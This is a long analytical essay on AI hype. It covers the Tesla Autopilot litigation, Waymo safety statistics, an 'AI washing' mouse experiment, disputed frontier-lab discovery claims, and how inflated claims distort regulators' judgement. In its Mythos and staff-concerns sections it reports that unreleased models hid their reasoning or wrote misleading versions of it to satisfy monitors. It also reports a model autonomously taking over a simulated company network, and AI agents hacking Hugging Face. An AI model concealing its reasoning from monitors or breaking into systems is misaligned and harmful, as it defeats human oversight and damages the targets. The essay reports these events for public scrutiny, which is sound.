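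Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The cut would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief the same day, objecting that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not industry standard.

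The states argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. The argument has some merit, since a carmaker that fears huge verdicts might hold back a feature that prevents crashes. But Tesla could have kept Autopilot and reduced its risk by preventing drivers from using it on roads it was not designed for.

### Waymo's comparison

Before the crash, Musk had said that Autopilot would have saved about half a million people if every car had it. This figure would be very hard to check without knowing which deaths he meant, over what period, and how he concluded that Autopilot would have prevented them.

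Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, makes a more specific claim. It says its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in November. Anyone with the crash records and mileage could repeat the calculation, and Waymo publishes crash data online.

Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, a figure invented for illustration. Waymo's cars would then have had 180. Chance might move the 180 up or down by about 27, which would put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%, so chance is a minor concern with this many miles.

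The human comparison is a bigger problem, because Waymo has to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets, and drivers don't report every minor collision. If the estimate of 1,000 were too high and the real figure were 800, the reduction would fall to about 78%. But the estimate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

The claim is also limited to injuries, so it doesn't show that deaths fell by the same percentage. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

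A passenger who trusts a driverless taxi too much also does not make it more dangerous, because the passenger has no driving to neglect, whereas McGee was driving when he looked away. An accurate figure matters most to people deciding whether to ride in the car or allow it on their streets.

### An AI label on an ordinary mouse

Studies of cars can't easily separate the effect of a claim from the effect of the product, because Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist differ as systems as well as in name. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, avoided this problem by giving people the same office computer mouse with different descriptions.

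The study's 28 student participants used a mouse to click targets under three conditions, in varying order. In one, the researchers called it a normal mouse. In another, they said that predictive AI would correct jerky movements. In the third, they said that AI would adjust the cursor using body signals from a sensor under the participant's left hand. The sensor measured nothing. To make the story convincing, the researchers staged a small setup error and asked people to take off their watches to prevent "measurement errors". Nobody suspected a trick, even when the researchers asked about deception at the end.

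They measured performance with Fitts' Law, a standard way to compare pointing devices. A target is harder to hit if it is farther away or smaller:

difficulty in bits = log₂(2 × distance ÷ width)

A target 32 pixels wide and 256 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Someone who takes 0.8 seconds to reach it has a throughput of 5 bits per second. The researchers adjusted the width for the scatter of each person's clicks, so people could not raise their score by clicking quickly and carelessly.

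| Description of the mouse | Expected performance (1 to 7) | Throughput (bits per second) | Missed clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.00% |
| With predictive AI | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.21% |
| With AI and a body sensor | 5.64 | 5.60 | 8.97% |

The AI descriptions raised expectations by about two points on a seven-point scale. The more elaborate story about the sensor raised them no more than the simpler one. Throughput differed by about 1%, and neither that difference nor the difference in missed clicks was statistically significant.

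Using the mouse did not completely correct the false impression. In standard questionnaires afterwards, participants reported no reliable difference in effort or ease of use. But in interviews, many described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster, and a company could truthfully quote many of these comments in an advertisement even though the feature did not exist. One participant was pleased to be making smaller hand movements. Some wondered whether they had simply improved with practice.

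The way the question was asked may partly explain the expectation effect. The researchers told participants about all three conditions at the start, then asked how well they would do "compared to the other configurations". That encourages people to rate the AI versions higher. The sample was also too small to rule out a slight effect on performance, and nearly all the students came from technical fields.

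More importantly, people in the experiment could not overtrust the mouse, because they still did all the pointing themselves. An inflated claim is more dangerous when it leads people to stop checking a system's output. Von Felten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that came closer to testing this, in which Leffrang and Mueller labelled an ordinary statistical model "AI". The label changed people's opinion of the model but not how much they followed its advice. In another study they cite, people thought a system more competent when researchers called it "AI", but in some settings they also trusted it less. A label can raise expectations without making people more willing to rely on the product.

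### Boasting and hiding

In the 2025 experiment *AI-washing*, people condemned a company for hiding its use of AI but not for falsely claiming to use it, which may reflect cynicism about such boasts. The 401 American participants read about a fictitious health insurer that gave them less cover than they had hoped for. They learned what the company said about its use of AI, and then whether it really used it. Those who discovered hidden AI felt more betrayed, which helped explain their harsher judgement.

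Using a health insurer as the example probably affected the result. Someone who receives disappointing cover and then learns that the company secretly used AI may suspect that the AI was responsible. An insurer that falsely claims to use AI has lied, but the lie doesn't change the customer's cover. Participants might have been much less forgiving if the false claim had been about a car's brakes or a cancer test.

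Everyone in the experiment was also told the truth before being asked for their opinion. Customers are seldom told, so the results cannot show whether people would have recognized the exaggeration on their own. The study did not test whether people who have come to expect exaggeration also reject accurate claims, which is the main danger of cynicism.

### Exaggerated threats

Companies that sell protection against AI have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous it is. In 2025, researchers at MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, which linked about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figure came from an analysis of about 2,800 incidents.

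Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. The paper even included Emotet, a criminal operation that predates today's AI tools. MIT Sloan took the paper down in the autumn of 2025.

Even with better evidence, the percentage would have been easy to misread, because the paper counted all attacks by groups that it said used AI, whether or not AI played a part in each attack. If a gang carried out 100 attacks and used a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note, this method would link all 100 attacks to AI. The translation may not have made even that one attack more harmful.

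A hospital that believed the 80% figure might put off improving its backups, which would help it recover from any ransomware, and instead buy a product marketed as stopping AI attacks. No one seems to have studied whether the paper changed anyone's spending. The paper's withdrawal also does not show that the true share is low. Attackers do use AI, so dismissing the whole threat because of one bad estimate would also be a mistake.

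Critics worry that warnings of human extinction from AI, some of which come from the companies that build it, distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

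Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that each new fear displaces an old one.

Dramatic warnings could still distract institutions. People can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislature can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The experiments measured what individuals said after reading a few headlines, so they could not show how several years of such warnings affect a committee's agenda.

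### Why an expectations gap does not settle who is right

In October 2026 Anthropic published surveys of its own staff and of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The gap could mean that Anthropic's employees believe the company's publicity or that the public has not noticed how fast AI is improving, and the surveys alone cannot show which explanation is right.

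Anthropic's staff know more about AI than the public and can see systems the public cannot. They are also more likely to have joined the company because they expected AI to become very powerful, and many would gain financially if it did. The public has less at stake. These differences are reasons to expect the two groups to disagree, but we can't tell from them what AI will do by 2030.

The size of the gap can also mislead. Someone who thinks a discovery is 60% likely may say they expect it, while someone who thinks it is 45% likely may say they do not. If every employee held the first view and every member of the public held the second, the survey could show 100% against 0%, even though their estimates differed by only 15 percentage points. Likewise, 91% of staff expecting a discovery does not mean that they think it is 91% likely.

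The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which suggests that they disagree mainly in their forecasts of how quickly it will improve, rather than about any current product. Both groups could still be wrong about current capabilities, since they could be relying on the same mistaken reports. Anthropic could learn more by asking for probabilities, defining "Nobel-level" in advance and checking the answers in 2030.

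### Separating advertising from the news

Hardly any research isolates what a vendor's marketing does to people's judgement of risk. Most people hear about AI from several sources that repeat one another. Tesla, for example, does not pay for traditional advertising, according to a court ruling quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). It reaches customers through its website, social media, press conferences and Musk's personal Twitter account. When a newspaper reports what Musk has said about self-driving cars, it is repeating Tesla's own claim.

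It has also been hard to prove in court who saw a vendor's claim. California drivers sued Tesla over its statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In 2025 Judge Rita Lin let them sue as a group, reasoning that thousands of buyers had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out that decision because the drivers could not show that every member of the group had seen it (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard for such cases (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

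A researcher could avoid this problem by randomly assigning which claims people see. For example, a carmaker could give some buyers its usual brochure and others one that lists the situations in which the system fails. Cameras in the cars could then record how long each group looked away from the road. No buyer would receive a more misleading brochure than the one already in use. But the carmaker would have to agree to the experiment, and a clear result could be used as evidence against the company in court.

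Tesla discontinued the Autopilot feature along with its name in January 2026. If researchers compared how attentive drivers were before and after, any difference could be due to either change.

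## Have the strongest claims of frontier developers held up?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have claimed that their systems can make scientific discoveries and that some are too dangerous to release. This section compares four claims about discoveries that OpenAI or Anthropic made between October 2025 and October 2026, all of which drew public responses from outside experts. Two held up, one was false and one is still in dispute. Because experts rarely check obscure claims, these four are not a random sample and can't show what share of such claims are true.

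### Ten problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to Fortune (2025). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions, and Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of them.

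According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, had correctly described the problems as "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which made the claim false whether "finding" a solution meant looking it up or working it out. He deleted the post.

GPT-5 had still done something useful, and Weil could have described it accurately. The model had found papers that the owner of the website had missed, and finding such papers can save a mathematician from wasting months on a question that an obscure paper has already answered.

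### An Erdős conjecture that did fall

Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with a maximum of n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

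The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is small, but any fixed δ above zero disproves the conjecture.

Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Sawin explains that the natural way to improve on it, choosing another number system and adding more and more points, only gives Erdős's result again. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems.

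Nine outside mathematicians, including Sawin and Bloom, checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Tim Gowers writes that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to construct a counterexample.

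They also had reservations. Bloom was less impressed when he learned that the result was a counterexample, since a proof that Erdős was right would probably have required new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample in about the same time if they had looked for one, though she adds that they had no particular reason to look. She also criticises the model's paper for not properly citing earlier work with closely related ideas.

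None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim that AI had solved a prominent open problem on its own. The company's staff were also more careful this time. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

### A refutation with no practical use

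On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly a computer can solve the following puzzle. There are n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The computer must decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

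There are 2^n possible settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. Cleverer methods than trying them all exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, explains that the new algorithm needs roughly this many:

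2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)), where C is a constant

The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c.

Before publishing, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose conjecture OpenAI claimed to have refuted. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. The company also published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, Anthropic released its own refutation and other researchers posted simpler proofs.

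The result is true, but it will not speed up anyone's software. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. A company that cited the theorem to sell faster scheduling software would be overclaiming.

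Lance Fortnow, one of the blog's two writers, wrote in 2022 that the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), he admits that he failed to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs within five years.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a product

A written proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a mathematician can check it without access to the model that produced it. The company's motives don't affect whether the proof is correct.

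Lean makes checking a proof much faster. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible-sounding filler. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps, which a tired human reader may miss. When AI helped find a counterexample to another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, in July 2026, someone had already checked it in Lean by the time Buzzard woke up.

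Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the company says it means. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. A Lean version of the unit distance disproof, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems. The researchers compared both theorems by hand with the original publications.

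Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, thinks that checking the unit distance proof went smoothly because the argument is only a few pages long, and that people would have been less willing to check a longer one. Impagliazzo called the first version of the other proof completely unreadable.

Most product claims are about how often something works. If a company says its software spots 95% of dangerous drug interactions, a single case cannot prove or refute the claim. A hospital would need to test the software on many cases that the company did not choose. Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, the software's accuracy could change after a major update, so the hospital would need to test it again.

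Claims about AI's mathematical ability have the same problem, even if every published proof is correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, calls the work incredibly impressive but points out that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. If those 372 were all the problems the AI solved, OpenAI must have given it more than 3,700.

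Wood makes the related point that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. An engineer who asks a model for a calculation and can't quickly check it needs to know that rate, which the published successes don't show.

### An enzyme discovery with a disputed origin

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the new system did.

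Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

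The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. If true, this rules out the most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the search, but it does not address Mestre's own explanation. To test that explanation, outsiders would need to see Anthropic's records of the instructions staff gave the agents and of who picked this pattern out of everything the agents found. The match could also be a coincidence, since two groups searching the same public databases may well find the same thing.

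Mestre's objection supports part of Anthropic's claim, because the finding is less likely to be a mistake by the agents if another team had already found the same system. The dispute is about whether the discovery was new and how much of it was Claude's work.

In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and it had a machine-checked proof in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. Checking the proof in Lean can show that it is correct, but cannot settle a dispute over where the idea came from.

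### Are warnings a kind of advertising?

Developers also warn that their models are dangerous, and critics doubt their motives. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of catastrophe are hype just as promises of abundance are, because both present AI as immensely powerful. On this view, a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also promoting the model's abilities to investors.

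David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspects that developers want rules that favour them. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier developers in November 2026, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. A large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor can. But if Anthropic hoped its warnings would win favour with the current government, they have not worked very well. The Pentagon has excluded its models, and the FTC is investigating the company.

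The opposing view is that developers mean what they say, because warnings can cost them sales and invite regulation. Some evidence comes from outside tests, the cost of holding models back and the views of employees.

### What outside testers found in Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic instead gave access to a coalition of large technology companies. Outsiders were able to test the warning, which also looks like an advertisement for the model.

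The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had run the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with older models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that Mythos was "a step up over previous frontier models".

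Mythos solved 73% of expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text. It also completed a 32-step takeover of an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed the takeover before. But The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the network had no security monitoring and nobody defending it.

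That gap matters because the danger of a 30% success rate depends on whether the target notices failed attempts. An attacker who could make five independent attempts unnoticed would have an 83% chance of at least one success. A company that watches its network might lock the attacker out after the first failure. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn therefore considers it still an open question whether Mythos is a fundamental threat.

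A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three takeovers to six, but not the success on the second simulation.

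The institute had underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Because a competitor's model also beat the forecast, the progress is hard to dismiss as Anthropic's publicity.

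OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which shows that the danger from AI agents extends beyond simulations. The incident does not show what Mythos could do to a well-defended bank.

### Withheld models and worried staff

Holding back a model costs a company sales, but perhaps less than it seems. The company can still use the model for its own research and let selected customers try it. It also gets publicity if the model's results impress people who can't buy it.

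Delaying a model's training is better evidence of sincerity, because it slows the company's research as well as its sales, and the public may never hear about it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. How much this slowed the company depends on how long the delay lasted. OpenAI described a possible future delay, saying that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

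Mills also reports that many employees no longer believe the two companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

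Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and some thought their bosses were out of touch with the danger. These statements fit poorly with the theory that warnings are marketing, because a company would be unlikely to promote itself that way. Investors may like to hear that a company has a very powerful model, but not that the company may never be able to sell it.

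The report has limits as evidence because its sources are anonymous, "many" could mean a small minority of several thousand people, and the most worried employees are probably the most willing to talk to a journalist. Outsiders can confirm that the internal models are powerful by reading the proofs, but they have much less evidence about how hard the models are to control.

### How a warning can be self-serving and true

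Anthropic may have a commercial motive for its claims about what Mythos can do, but that doesn't make them false.

A developer's motives affect how much people can learn from a warning they cannot check. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention. The warning should raise the outsider's estimate only from 20% to 22%. If an independent test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a positive result would raise the estimate from 20% to 69%.

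A sceptic who takes a self-interested warning as a sign that the model is safe goes further than the evidence allows. With the invented numbers, the developer's motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but the chance of danger is still about 20%.

A warning often comes with a proposed remedy, which needs its own evidence. The tests of Mythos support Anthropic's claim that its model could carry out serious attacks, but they don't show who should be allowed to build such models or which rules would work. Sacks could be right that Amodei's plan would favour large companies even if Amodei is right about the danger.

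## How do unreliable claims distort a regulator's judgement?

Legislators and regulators hear far more claims about AI than they can check. Some come from companies with a product to sell, and others from companies warning about their own models. If many of these claims turn out to be false, officials have good reason to discount all of them, including the true ones.

### What an announcement is worth

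Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much force a true claim loses. Take a regulator who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can break into a power company's network without human help. If it can, vendors will announce this 95% of the time. If it can't, they will announce it anyway 10% of the time. After an announcement, the regulator should put the probability at 70%:

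(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.19 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.70

If vendors instead announce absent capabilities 80% of the time, the same announcement should raise the regulator's estimate only to 23%:

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.23

The table applies these rates to 1,000 possible capabilities, of which 200 exist. It adds an independent test that detects a real capability 80% of the time and wrongly reports an absent one 10% of the time.

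| | Vendors announce 10% of absent capabilities | Vendors announce 80% of absent capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Real capabilities announced | 190 | 190 |
| Absent capabilities announced | 80 | 640 |
| Share of announcements that are true | 70% | 23% |
| Announced real capabilities that the test detects | 152 | 152 |
| Announced absent capabilities that the test wrongly reports | 8 | 64 |
| Share of positive tests that are correct | 95% | 70% |

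Vendors make the same 190 true announcements in both cases, but in the second the regulator has to distinguish them from 640 false ones. A company that tells the truth loses credibility because other companies make false claims.

After a positive test, the probability that the capability exists returns to 70%, the level that an announcement alone would justify if vendors seldom exaggerated. The test misses 38 of the 190 real capabilities, so after a negative result in the second case the capability still has about a 6% chance of existing. The calculation also assumes that false claims and test errors have unrelated causes. If a vendor helped to choose the test questions, false claims and false positives would tend to occur together, and the regulator would learn less from the test.

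### How sure a regulator needs to be

The formula gives a probability, but a regulator also has to weigh the harm that each mistake would do. To keep expected losses low, the regulator should act when the probability is above this threshold:

cost of a needless rule ÷ (cost of a needless rule + cost of ignoring a real capability)

If ignoring a real capability and imposing a needless rule are equally harmful, the regulator should act when the capability is more than 50% likely to be real. It would act on an announcement at 70% but ignore the same announcement at 23%, so the exaggeration changes the decision. If ignoring a real capability would do nine times as much harm as a needless rule, the threshold falls to 10%, and the regulator should act before anyone announces anything. Exaggeration should therefore matter less for the gravest harms than it first appears to, provided that officials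 weigh the two mistakes this way.

The rates of 10% and 80% aren't fixed either, because companies decide what to announce and their motives change. A company has reason to exaggerate if an announcement wins it a contract, but to stay quiet if the announcement brings inspectors. Companies will therefore change what they announce once a regulator starts acting on their announcements.

Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could keep a record of each one's claims and trust the careful companies more. OpenAI's record would include both its false claim about ten Erdős problems and its correct disproof of an Erdős conjecture seven months later. But someone has to check which claims were true, and a new company has no record.

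### Deepfakes and "super intelligence"

Officials can err by writing rules for AI capabilities that do not exist or by neglecting capabilities that do. Clear cases of the first mistake are hard to find. The nearest may be election deepfakes, fake recordings or images of candidates, which many American states restricted before the 2024 election. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) list AI manipulation of elections among the risks that were widely thought imminent but have not materialised, citing their review of 78 election deepfakes.

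Laws on election deepfakes are an imperfect example of unreliable claims distorting judgement, because the capability was real. In January 2024, a robocall with a fake version of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home. Legislators seem to have overestimated the software's effect on elections, not what it could do, and some of the laws may have deterred people. There is also no evidence that vendors' claims led to the laws, since companies did not advertise voice generators as a way to swing elections.

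Inflated language has entered American policy. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would now be called "super intelligence". The government's AI testing body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such terms distort people's understanding of what the systems do and misdirect their concern.

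Vendors may not have caused the name change either. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, guesses that Trump simply disliked the word "artificial" because it sounded fake. A new name also doesn't require anyone to test for different things, so its practical effect may be small.

### How American officials changed their minds

Cases in which officials neglected a real capability are easier to document. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. In February, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that many officials then believed fears about AI's capabilities were greatly exaggerated.

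David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he argued that five American companies were competing closely, that no single superintelligence was taking over, and that people still had to prompt AI models heavily and check their output. Much of this was reasonable at the time, and Sacks added that the situation could change.

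After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House came to see the model's hacking ability as a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials began discussing government reviews of new models before release, an idea they had recently mocked. Platformer's writer thinks officials should have taken the danger seriously all along. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the sequence of events does not depend on his opinion.

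The new policy nearly failed. A draft order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, but Fortune (2026) reports that Trump backed away from it in May after a last-minute push led by Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Trump signed a version on June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order forbids using it to create a licensing requirement.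 A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) now describes models that can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex attacks "with minimal human input".

Earlier hype may have contributed to the neglect. Sacks had accused the people who warned about AI of fearmongering to capture regulators, which is a reason to give their warnings almost no weight, as in the case where an announcement raises belief only to 23%. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes a related worry among experts who favour stronger rules, that Washington would overreact when models such as GPT-5 fell short of the hype and would lose interest in regulation.

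But officials had other reasons to reject safety rules, including competition with China and a general dislike of regulation. Nobody has shown that they would have acted sooner if companies had exaggerated less. The final lobbying was also about how the order would affect the industry, with companies on both sides.

Biden's order shows why the two mistakes can be hard to tell apart at the time. In early 2025, an official could have called it a rule for dangers that did not exist, but a year later it looked merely early. It also required companies to find out what their models could do, which does much less harm than a ban if the dangerous capability turns out not to exist.

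### Ten million dollars a year

False claims also waste the time of the few people in government who can test AI. At the rates in the table, an office with time to examine 100 announcements would find about 70 real capabilities if vendors seldom exaggerated, but only 23 if they usually did. Nobody appears to have measured how much staff time governments lose this way. 4S, an academic society that studies science and technology, says in a post that hype in general creates pressure to respond quickly and draws effort away from essential but unglamorous work.

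CAISSI has little time to waste. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

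Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that a closer connection to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The public can't easily judge who is right, because the center has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

A small office has to rely on outside expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale built DualChem, a set of tests to help government agencies judge how risky AI models are in chemistry. Scale makes its money by supplying data to AI developers, and Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025. DualChem may be an excellent test, and Scale probably knows more about building benchmarks than most agencies do. But if the government depends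 on industry both for claims about models and for the means of checking them, errors in the claims and in the checks are less likely to be independent, and the government will learn less from a positive test than the table suggests.

At least one developer, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. But in September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

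### Which mistake should worry governments more?

Lee Vinsel, a Virginia Tech professor who studies technology and society, popularised the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's inflated claims and repeats them as dangers. Vice applied it to stories in which AI fires nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips. If a company says its product can manipulate anyone, a critic may demand protection from the product without checking whether the claim is true. The regulator then hears the same claim from two sources that seem opposed, and may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

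Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes Vinsel's 2024 complaint that researchers denounce present injustices in public but then choose to study hyped technologies that few people use. If he is right, many advertised dangers will never arrive, and people who study them will miss harms that are already happening. They could overlook ordinary failures, such as a school scanner that misses knives. Merchant similarly warns that the belief in an all-powerful AI positions Anthropic and OpenAI to make enormous profits.

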